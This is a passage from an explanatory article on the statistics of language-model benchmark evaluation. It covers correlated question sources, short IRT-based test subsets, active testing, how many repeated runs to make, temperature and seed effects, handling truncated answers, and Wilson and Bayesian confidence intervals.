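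The second experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. The results of 129 AI systems were already public, so the pilot required no new runs. Qiu used ten of the systems to predict the spread for the other 119 on a test of 40 tasks. Repositories mattered far less than templates had, with a typical correlation of 0.037. Taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, which made the 40 tasks about as informative as 26 chosen at random. The predicted ratio was 1.27 and the measured ratio was 1.25. Predictions based on only three earlier systems were nearly as good as those based on ten. The prediction was less accurate when all 40 tasks came from one repository, with a predicted ratio of 1.24 and a measured ratio of 1.16.

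This experiment also shows why weights matter. Qiu picked repositories with equal probability, which overrepresented tasks in small repositories and made the unweighted average 3 to 4 points too low.

Qiu then used the pilots to correct the intervals, multiplying their width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Coverage of single-run accuracy on the concentrated tests rose to 93–98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench Verified. The correction worked even with a single repository, where resampling repositories had zero coverage because there was only one to draw.

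The correction failed for pass@16, where coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot's estimates of the correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions it contained. One reason may be that 16 attempts at a problem yield only one yes-or-no result for pass@16, which leaves little data for estimating a correlation. A pilot of 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%. Qiu advises evaluators to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

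Qiu found that the first analysis had split the templates separately at each level of difficulty, so versions of the same original question ended up in both the pilot and the held-out data. This made the pass@16 correction look better than it was. Qiu also found that ρ can reflect changes in the mix of problems. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no recorded sources, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula fitted fairly well. But the extra variance came from changes in the mix and disappeared when Qiu held the mix constant. An evaluator should therefore stratify by subject and difficulty before estimating the effect of shared sources.

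The held-out tests are strong evidence for the method, but other evaluators cannot simply reuse the value of 0.74, which comes from one small model on one benchmark. Even on SWE-bench Verified, the correlation differed about tenfold between systems. A pilot can also use more model calls than it saves. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the result. If there are enough sources, taking one question from each avoids the need to estimate the correlation.

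### Short tests built from earlier models' answers

Some researchers try to save money by choosing particular questions instead of drawing them at random. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, to 100 questions. A model's answers to those 100 predicted its score on the full test with an average error of about 2 points.

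The method relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams such as the SAT. It describes each model by a set of abilities θ, and each question by the abilities it requires, α, and its difficulty, β. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β)).

Polo and colleagues estimated α and β from the answers of several hundred earlier models. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar values and picked a representative question from each, weighting it by the size of its group. To score a new model, they estimated θ from its answers to these 100 questions and used the formula to predict its answers to the rest. The final score combined those predictions with the model's weighted score on the 100 questions.

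The short test has 100 questions, 99% fewer than the full test's 14,000. For a model with 80% accuracy, a random sample would need about 255 questions to match the short test's average error of 2 points, so the short test uses about 60% fewer questions than random sampling.

The method assumes that questions that were hard for earlier models will also be hard for a new one. Each of the 100 questions represents a group of about 140, grouped together because earlier models tended to get them all right or all wrong. If a new model can answer the representative question but not the rest of its group, the estimate will be about one point too high, and several such errors in the same direction will add up. Polo and colleagues warn of larger errors for models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones, and recommend updating the selection regularly. In their tests, the method still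 worked on the most recent models, but these were all from January 2024 or earlier.

Later tests have been less favorable. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per new model. When the old and new models came from the same mix, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points, against 4.8 for a random sample. The researchers then used the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%, which is much closer to what happens when a company releases a better model. The same method's error rose to 12.8 points, while random sampling's was 4.6. The combined method from tinyBenchmarks had an error of only 4.7 points, but it was no longer better than random sampling.

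For the stronger models, doubling the random sample to 100 questions reduced its error to 3.1 points, lower than the error of any method with 50. Zhang and colleagues write that this holds for similar models too, but their averages don't support that, since random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions and the best method had an error of 2.7 with 50.

Other comparisons also found that choosing questions deliberately has little advantage over random selection. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that picking the most informative questions did not reliably beat random selection at any subset size. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that ranking similar models consistently often takes as many as 250 questions, and that random sampling is competitive with deliberate selection at that size.

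Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, ran the broadest comparison, on 70 benchmarks. On 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.65 points for tinyBenchmarks and 3.47 for random subsets. When the researchers selected questions using older models and tested newer ones, the errors were 2.27 and 2.01, respectively. The main comparison put tinyBenchmarks at a disadvantage because it gave the method data from only five earlier models. The method originally used hundreds, and methods of this type improve with more data.

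A few random subsets, however, are much too easy or too hard. Since models tend to struggle with the same questions, an unlucky subset shifts all their scores in the same direction, and testing more models doesn't help. To reduce this risk, Ling and colleagues propose BestRand. The evaluator runs five cheap models on a random pool four times as large as the planned test, draws 128 random subsets from it, and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. This reduced the average error on text benchmarks from 3.47 to 2.92 points, and from 2.01 to 1.73 for newer models.

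### Active testing

Active testing also concentrates on informative questions, but it selects them partly by chance. A second model, the surrogate, estimates which questions the model under test is likely to get wrong. The evaluator samples those questions with higher probability and gives each one a smaller weight in the average to compensate. Because of this weighting, a bad surrogate makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

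Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that active testing typically reduced the error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. Their tasks mostly involved classifying short texts, for example as positive or negative, and the models were older ones that answered with a single label. In one case the method did badly because it kept selecting examples with wrong labels. Of 136 suspicious examples, 67% were mislabeled, and removing all 136 solved the problem. An evaluator who uses active testing should therefore check the answer key with particular care.

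In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the same approach to models that write out their answers, but it didn't beat random sampling. If the surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the tested model, that question is unlikely to be selected. If it is selected, it gets a very large weight and can distort the whole estimate.

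An alternative is to use stratified sampling. A cheaper model answers every question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers disagree. The evaluator then draws questions at random within each group, taking a larger share of the test from groups with more disagreement, which approximates the Neyman allocation. The method suits black-box evaluation because it needs no access to token probabilities. On average, it required 22.9% fewer questions for the same precision. For GPT-5.4 on GPQA-Diamond, with GPT-5.4 Nano as the cheaper model, 22 questions gave the same precision as 30. Preparing that test took 1,980 answers from Nano, which is worthwhile if experts have to mark each answer by hand but not if a good answer key already exists.

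### Checking a short test on a new model

Most of the evidence in these experiments comes from older systems, and GPT-5.4 is one of the few recent reasoning models included. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), however, examined 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, and GPT-5.1. It predicted each model's scores on whole benchmarks from earlier models' results and up to ten of the model's own scores. A few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than additional data on older models did. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which also predicts scores across benchmarks, found that the newer models in one collection were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, whichever selection method it used.

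*Scales++* (2025) selects questions by the mental skills they demand, without using earlier models' answers. This avoids what the paper calls the "fragile assumption" that new models fail where old ones did, but the chosen questions may still be unrepresentative for a particular model.

The score from a short test does not reveal when the assumption fails. The pattern of answers may reveal it, if the new model misses questions that nearly all earlier models got right and solves ones they got wrong. A random sample of questions is a more reliable check. Suppose the short test predicts an accuracy of 80%, but the model gets only 140 of 200 randomly chosen questions right (70%). The random sample's standard error is about 3.2 points, so the 10-point gap is strong evidence that the prediction is wrong.

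An evaluator who has a random sample of questions can also use earlier models' answers to improve the estimate of a new model's score. The method that Zhang and colleagues recommend predicts the new model's score on every question, then corrects the average prediction using the prediction errors on the questions the model answered. For stronger new models, using 50 questions, this reduced the average error from 4.6 points with the random sample alone to 4.0 points. With 200 questions, both methods had an average error of 2.0 points.

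## Deciding how many runs to make and under what settings

An evaluator with a fixed budget can either use more questions or run each question more times. The better choice depends on how much of the error comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question, and on whether the evaluator wants to estimate benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the model's expected score on question i. If the grader marks answers right or wrong, pᵢ is the probability of a right answer. The score on any one run is pᵢ plus noise with mean zero and variance wᵢ. The variances of independent runs add, so the total score over K runs has variance K × wᵢ. The average score is that total divided by K, so its variance is K × wᵢ divided by K², or wᵢ/K.

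The values of pᵢ also differ from question to question. Let B be their variance (the between-question variance) and W the average of the wᵢ (the within-question variance). The noise averages zero on easy and hard questions alike, so it is uncorrelated with pᵢ, and the two variances add. For n independent questions with K runs each,

variance of the average score = (B + W/K) / n.

More questions reduce both parts of the variance, but more runs reduce only the W term. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the B term drops out and the variance is W/(nK).

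Miller works through a case in which pᵢ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes its variance B = 1/12. A right-or-wrong answer has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 across questions. Two thirds of the variance of a single run therefore comes from randomness in the answers and one third from differences between questions. The table applies these values to tests of 200 and 800 questions.

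| Design | Model calls | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run | 200 | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 200 questions, 4 runs | 800 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 2.0 points | 0 |
| 800 questions, 1 run | 800 | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |

For generalized accuracy, asking 800 questions once is better than asking 200 questions four times, and better even than asking 200 questions an unlimited number of times. More generally, one run per question is best when new questions cost nothing. With a budget of C calls and K runs per question, the number of questions is n = C/K. The variance of the estimate is then (KB + W)/C, where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs of the same question. This is lowest when K is 1.

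An evaluator who samples K answers to each of n questions should compute the standard error for generalized accuracy by applying the usual formula to the n question averages. Treating all nK answers as independent would make the interval too narrow because, like questions from the same source, answers to the same question tend to be correlated.

### Measuring the two parts

A single run shows only the total, B + W, which for right-or-wrong marks is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average accuracy.

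Two runs per question are enough to estimate W and B. The two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the noise variance, so W is half the share of questions on which they disagree. Suppose a model averages 70% on 200 questions and its two runs disagree on 40 of them. Then W is about 0.10 and B is about (0.7 × 0.3) − 0.10 = 0.11. The standard error for generalized accuracy would be 3.2 points with one run per question, 2.8 with two and 2.3 with an unlimited number.

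With more runs, the evaluator can estimate W by averaging p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) over the questions, where p̂ is the share of a question's runs that are correct. B is the variance of the p̂ values minus W/K. The regression models that Keller and colleagues recommend also split the variance and estimate each question's difficulty.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured W and B for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems, which left little noise to average out. For the median model, W was about a third of B, so even unlimited runs would narrow its interval for generalized accuracy by only 14%. Among models with consistent settings, the largest possible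 reduction was 23%.

In the same data, pooling the 495 answers from one prompt as if they were independent typically made the interval 2.05 times too narrow for generalized accuracy and 1.96 times too wide for benchmark accuracy.

These models ran at a low temperature of 0.3, and most had a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Scores can vary more between runs when models reason at greater length and with more randomness. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 by training them on R1's outputs. The tests used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. In 64 runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the smallest model's score ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%.

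The number of runs that Sun and colleagues calculated for this model implies a standard deviation of about 5.9 points between runs. W is then about 30 × 0.059² = 0.10, roughly half of the total variance. The table shows the effect of repeating runs in this case, with the 30 problems treated as a random draw when estimating generalized accuracy.

| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
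|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 6.1 points |
| 64 | 0.7 points | 5.9 points |

With 64 runs, the evaluator knows the model's score on AIME 2024 to within about a point and a half. The uncertainty about its score on similar problems is eight times as large, and more runs would hardly reduce it.

### Choosing K

New questions are rarely free, since someone has to write them and check the answers. Suppose that adding a question costs c_q and each run costs c_r. Minimizing (B + W/K)/n for a fixed total cost n(c_q + K × c_r) gives

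K = √[ (W/B) × (c_q/c_r) ].

If a question costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per question is √(2 × 50) = 10 in Miller's uniform case. Replacing the 2 with 0.28, the ratio Zhou and colleagues use for their benchmark, gives between 3 and 4. A rough guess at the costs is enough, because precision changes little near the best number of runs. According to Zhou and colleagues, making five runs widens the interval by only 1.3% if questions are ten times as expensive as assumed, and by 9% if they are a tenth as expensive. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per question, then spending most of the remaining budget on questions.

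*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that routinely repeating questions wastes model calls. In its example, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions. Running each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used all the available questions before varying the prompt's wording.

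For benchmark accuracy, the calculation starts from s, the standard deviation of the whole test's score from one run to the next. To estimate that accuracy within a margin of d with 90% confidence, Sun and colleagues use

K = (1.645 × s / d)².

For the smallest model on AIME 2024, a margin of one point requires 93 runs. Across four distilled models, the same margin required 69 to 116 runs on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 but 14 to 28 on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions. An evaluator who does not know s can estimate it from an initial set of runs, calculate K, make the remaining runs and repeat the calculation. Using the same number of runs for every benchmark, such as 16 or 64, would be too few for some and more than necessary for others.

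Repeating only part of a test can be enough to measure a model's consistency. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who wants the average result of five runs at each of 880 coding tasks but can make only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If the five results for each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator cannot know that they agree without repeating some tasks. In the paper's plan, the evaluator runs all 880 tasks once and a random 220 a second time, making every choice before seeing any results. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the evaluator can justify a narrower interval around the estimated average.

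Cheng and colleagues tried this on recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the plan with 1,100 runs gave narrower intervals on average than a random selection of runs. The median reduction in width was 30.6%. These intervals are for benchmark accuracy only.

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent. Some systems accept a *seed*, a number that starts the random-number generator, and reusing it can produce the same answers again. When Sun and colleagues repeated tests of the smallest model with a fixed seed, in 37 of 48 cases the average score never changed after the first run. Evaluators should therefore use a new seed for each run and turn off any software that stores and reuses earlier answers.

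### How much scores varied in practice

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied nine small reasoning models from early 2025, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model with 20 seeds on AIME 2024, the 40-problem AMC 2023 competition, and the larger MATH-500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with scores varying most on the two small tests.

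The upper figure of 15 points is hard to reconcile with independent runs. On 30 fixed questions, the standard deviation of a single run's score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and none in the paper's table of final results is above 9.0. The figure may instead describe the range of scores. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single run on AIME is a poor basis for choosing between models.

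Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Ten is a reasonable minimum, but for the smallest distilled model it would still leave a 95% interval of nearly 4 points on either side, for benchmark accuracy alone. Hariri and colleagues found that ranking many similar models stably can take far more runs.

Many gains that developers had attributed to additional training disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. Developers had trained the smallest distilled model further with reinforcement learning to produce three Open-RS models, and had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. In ten new runs on AIME 2024, the three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original, and these differences are well within the noise. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, averaged 37.0% and was the only one of these variants with robust,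 significant gains across several benchmarks.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each test 30 times, using 12 models and six kinds of task. It also compared ten strategies, which are procedures for getting better answers from a single model, such as having it explore several lines of reasoning. On 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the leading strategy beat the runner-up in only 77% of head-to-head runs. In the corresponding comparison of models, OpenAI's o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%.

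A few more runs would make these orderings much more reliable. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 77% chance of scoring higher means the true gap is about 0.74 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. Averaging K runs divides that standard deviation by √K, so with five runs each, the better strategy would score higher about 95% of the time. For the two models, two runs each would be enough. These percentages apply only to the order on the same 100 questions.

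### Why token probabilities cannot replace repeated runs

When a model answers immediately, an evaluator can remove the within-question variance without repeated runs. For example, if a multiple-choice prompt makes the model give its answer as the first token, and the interface reports a probability of 0.7 for the correct letter, the evaluator can record 0.7 as the score instead of sampling an answer and marking it 0 or 1. One call then gives the same information as an unlimited number of runs. In the uniform case, this reduces the standard error from 3.5 to 2.0 points.

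This does not work for a model that reasons first, because the probability of the final token depends on the chain before it. Suppose a model's chains conclude that the answer is B, which is correct, 60% of the time, and C the other 40%. Once the model has written a chain ending in C, it may give C a probability of 99%, but that only measures how closely the answer follows from that chain. The evaluator needs the probability of B averaged over all the chains the model might have written, which is 60%. There are far too many chains to list, so the evaluator estimates this average from repeated runs, each of which draws a chain at random. Miller therefore recommends using token probabilities only for tests without a chain of thought.

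### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose likely tokens more often, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at the lower temperature.

Consider true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token, with the probability of a right answer spread evenly from 0 to 1 as before. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so a 51% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 49% chance becomes 0%. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A test of 200 such questions then has a standard error of 3.5 points for generalized accuracy, no matter how often the evaluator repeats it. At the normal temperature, repeated runs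 can bring the error close to 2.0 points.

Temperature can also change the average accuracy. If the model's probabilities of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, its accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero, because three quarters of the questions have a probability above one half. The effect on a reasoning model is harder to predict, because choosing the likeliest token at each of several thousand steps does not necessarily lead to the likeliest final answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and that higher temperatures tended to give better results but more variation.

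A temperature of zero may not make the answers repeatable. In ReasonBENCH, three strategies using GPT-4.1 Nano, which is not a reasoning model, varied about as much at zero as at 0.7. Potamitis and colleagues suggest the cause may be how the provider groups requests or routes them through the model, or randomness in the strategies themselves.

Evaluators should generally use the temperature that users will have, which for many hosted reasoning models is the only one available. Hochlehnert and colleagues instead advise choosing the best temperature for each model. That is fair to models that need different temperatures, but evaluators should make the choice using questions that aren't in the final evaluation. Otherwise, luck can inflate the score. If an evaluator tried eleven temperatures on AIME with ten runs each, and temperature made no difference, the best average would still be about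 3 points too high, assuming a standard deviation of 5.9 points between runs.

### Settings that define a different system

Averaging over runs reduces random variation between attempts under the same conditions, but not the effect of the conditions themselves. Giving a model a calculator, a longer token limit or a higher reasoning-effort setting makes it a different system with its own true accuracy. More runs under one set of conditions only give a more precise estimate of the accuracy under those conditions.

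Some evaluation programs always list the right answer to a GPQA-Diamond question as option A. When Sun and colleagues moved it or changed the order of the options, most scores changed by more than 5 points, while an exact repeat of the original test, with 64 runs, changed them by no more than 0.7. The models did better when the right answer came first.

Other settings had smaller effects on the distilled models. Scores varied by up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME problems that treat the diagrams differently. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than 2 points, as did splitting the model across two processors instead of one. Since exact repeats on AIME differed by up to 1.4 points, some of these smaller changes may be noise.

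Potatmitis and colleagues saw the difference between bias and noise when they clarified their prompts and improved the program that extracts the final answer. The average score for the simplest strategy, which asks for an answer without visible reasoning, rose from 0.11 to 0.31, while the confidence intervals stayed about as wide as before across the strategies. The original 0.11 had been consistent from run to run but had greatly understated what the model could do.

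They also varied the reasoning effort of three models, with ten runs at each setting. Higher effort used more tokens, but the differences in quality were too small to distinguish from noise. Effort may still matter, since ten runs can miss a modest gain and other tasks may benefit more. The effort setting belongs in the report because it changes the cost and may change the score.

Evaluators should fix and report any setting that users choose, such as effort or access to tools, or test several values and score each separately. They can randomize incidental details of the test, such as the order of the options, on each run, which turns a fixed bias into noise that averages out. Prompt wording can belong to either group. Evaluators should use the product's own prompt if the claim is about one product with one prompt, but sample several wordings if it is about the many ways people phrase a request,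 because repeating one wording doesn't measure performance on the others.

Hardware is harder to control. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. If each result averaged ten runs, as in most of their experiments, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest, so hardware may account for only part of the 8-point difference. Someone testing a hosted model cannot choose the hardware or see when it changes, but can record the date and exact model version and test competing models over the same period.

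### Truncated answers and failed calls

A reasoning model may reach its token limit before it gives an answer. The evaluator should normally count such a run as wrong, because a user with the same limit would have received no answer. Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 questions right and 30 wrong, and runs out of tokens on the other 20. Its accuracy under that limit is 75%. Leaving out the unfinished runs would raise the figure to 83%, but the model might well have failed on those questions even with more tokens. In the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, longer answers were more often wrong, even among those that finished.

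The 75% still applies only to the token limit used. A low limit can make a model look unable to solve problems that it would solve with more tokens, as critics pointed out in a dispute over long logic puzzles. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reducing the limit lowered accuracy, especially on problems that need long answers, and they recommend a generous limit. The report should state the limit and the share of runs that reached it. If that share is large, the evaluator can repeat the whole test with a higher limit and report both scores. Giving extra tokens only to the runs that failed would produce a score that doesn't match any system people use.

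If a call returns no response for a reason unrelated to the question, such as a lost connection, the evaluator can repeat it. If the cause depends on the question, such as a timeout after a very long chain of thought or a provider's filter blocking the request, the failure is part of the system's behavior and should count as a wrong answer. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, gives every planned run that fails a score of zero.

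Zhou and colleagues used different rules for two kinds of failure. They gave a response without usable code a score of zero. When five requests to GPT-4.1 for one problem returned nothing, they removed that problem for every model so that all models were compared on the same problems. This changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points.

The evaluator should write these rules down before the test, including how many times to retry, and apply them to every model. When the cause of some failures is unknown, the evaluator can calculate accuracy twice, counting the missing answers first as all wrong and then as all right. If 200 calls produce 150 right answers, 40 wrong answers and 10 missing ones, the accuracy is between 75% and 80%. Reporting only the 79% accuracy on the 190 completed calls would hide that range.

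## Putting an interval around an accuracy or a failure rate

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, works well for a large test on which the model gets many answers right and many wrong. It works badly for a short test or a nearly perfect score, and evaluations of reasoning models often involve both. Better formulas have existed since the 1920s and 1930s and are no harder to use.

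### Four intervals for the same score

Suppose a model answers n independent questions once each and gets x of them right, so its average score is s̄ = x/n. Let z = 1.96. The *normal-approximation* interval is

s̄ ± z √[ s̄(1 − s̄) / n ].

For 27 right answers out of 30, this interval runs from 79% to 101%. The upper end is impossible and the lower end is too high, because the formula calculates the standard error as if the true accuracy were exactly the observed 90%.

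The *Wilson* interval instead considers every possible accuracy p and calculates the standard error that p would imply. It keeps each p for which the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 7.9 points on 30 questions. A score of 90% is only 1.9 standard errors above 75%, so the Wilson interval includes 75%, which the normal interval leaves out. Solving for the two ends gives

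( s̄ + z²/2n ± z √[ s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/4n² ] ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

which for 27 out of 30 runs from 74% to 97%.

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower end, p_L, is the accuracy at which a model would get x or more questions right only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, p_U, is the accuracy at which it would get x or fewer right only 2.5% of the time:

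Σₖ₌ₓⁿ C(n, k) p_Lᵏ (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) p_Uᵏ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025.

For 27 out of 30, the interval runs from 73% to 98%. Its coverage never falls below 95%, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary.

The *Beta-posterior* interval is Bayesian. With a uniform prior on the model's accuracy, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. The interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile, which is 74% to 96% in the example. Hariri and colleagues put a separate uniform prior on every question, which pulled the overall estimate strongly toward 50%. Here a single prior covers the whole test, so the pull is slight and the posterior mean is 28/32 = 87.5%.

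| Method | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 900 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79% to 101% | 100% to 100% | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| Wilson | 74% to 97% | 89% to 100% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73% to 98% | 88% to 100% | 88.0% to 91.8% |
| Beta posterior | 74% to 96% | 89% to 99.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

When the model gets all 30 questions right, s̄(1 − s̄) is zero and the normal interval has no width, because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation among the scores. But a model with a true accuracy of 95% will get all 30 right about 21% of the time. Mainly because of these perfect scores, the normal interval would contain the true accuracy in only 78% of 30-question tests of this model, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval.

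All four intervals treat the questions as a random sample, so they describe generalized accuracy and are too wide for benchmark accuracy. They also assume one right-or-wrong mark per question. If there are several runs per question, or several questions per source, a common approximation is to calculate the appropriate standard error, find how many independent marks would give the same error, s̄(1 − s̄)/SE², and use that number as n in the Wilson formula. Suppose a model averages 90% over ten runs on each of 30 questions, and the question averages give a standard error of 4 points. That is equivalent to about 56 independent marks, and the Wilson interval runs from 79% to 95%. The approximation fails if every run is correct, because the standard error is then zero, but using the number of questions as n is a cautious alternative.

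### How often the intervals contain the true value

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. (The CLT, or Central Limit Theorem, is the basis of the normal approximation.) They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then measured the coverage of each kind of interval on the resulting 80,000 tests.

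Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals missed the true value 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. They missed it more often on shorter tests. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every test size, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

The bootstrap also failed. It draws many new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, and takes the interval from the spread of their averages. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for every test, but more resampling cannot add information missing from the scores. If a model gets all 30 questions right, every new sample contains only right answers, so this interval has zero width too.

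The simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the prior matches the true distribution, a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with accuracies concentrated near 17%, 50% or 83%, and with fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. With the concentrated accuracies, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide on small tests, but their coverage generally did not fall below the normal method's. The experiments are strong evidence against the normal method on small tests but give little reason to prefer the Bayesian interval to Wilson's.

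For questions that share sources, the simulation gave each source its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. Neither the ordinary standard error nor the clustered one gave correct coverage on small tests, which have too few sources for the clustered formula to work well. Only a Bayesian model with the same structure as the simulation worked at every test size. It draws 10,000 combinations of an overall accuracy and a degree of similarity within sources, weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed number of right answers from each source, and takes the interval from the weighted draws.

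This test was harsher than many real ones because its settings imply a typical intraclass correlation of about 0.6. That is close to the 0.74 that Qiu measured for mathematics templates but far above the 0.037 for code repositories. The Bayesian model also had an advantage because it used the same assumptions about the data as the simulation that generated them.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta-posterior intervals for independent questions, and Bayesian models for questions with shared sources and for measures that are not simple averages, such as the F1 score. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Bowyer and colleagues also say it is unclear how best to build a conventional interval for pass@k. On a large test, however, the evaluator can compute the unbiased estimator for each question and apply the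 ordinary standard error to those values.

### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends the normal approximation and considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. This advice and that of Bowyer and colleagues mostly concern tests of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Miller assumes "a large number of questions" and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions but object to using it with fewer than a few hundred. They deliberately set no exact limit because the number needed depends on the test.

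For a score of 900 out of 1,000, all the methods agree to within about 0.2 percentage points. For 90 out of 100, the normal interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9% and the Wilson interval from 82.6% to 94.5%. This difference matters if the evaluator has to show, for example, that accuracy is above 83%.

The accuracy of the normal method depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the number of questions. If a model gets 998 of 1,000 questions right, the normal method puts its failure rate between −0.08% and 0.48%. The Wilson interval is 0.05% to 0.73%, so the normal method understates the upper limit by about a third. On any test of at least 15 questions, the normal interval for accuracy extends past 100% whenever the model makes one, two or three mistakes. An evaluator can avoid this problem by always using the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong marks, since it has no disadvantage on large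 tests.

The normal method is still useful for fractional scores, such as partial credit or averages over several runs, because the Wilson formula doesn't directly apply to them. Miller's formula works for these scores if there are enough questions.

### Modeling ability and difficulty

The methods so far use only one model's average score. A *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) is a regression that uses every model's answer to every question. Keller and colleagues recommend it in NIST AI 800-3. A simple version for the probability pᵢⱼ that model j answers question i correctly is

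ln[ pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ] = aⱼ − dᵢ, with dᵢ ~ N(0, σ²).

The left side is the *log-odds*, which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The ability of model j is aⱼ, and the difficulty of question i is dᵢ. Difficulty here means only the tendency of the models in the study to get a question wrong, for whatever reason, and ability means only a model's tendency to get these questions right.

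The abilities are *fixed effects*, meaning the analyst estimates a separate value for each model. Difficulty is a *random effect*, meaning the analyst treats the questions as draws from a larger population whose difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This lets the regression estimate generalized accuracy.

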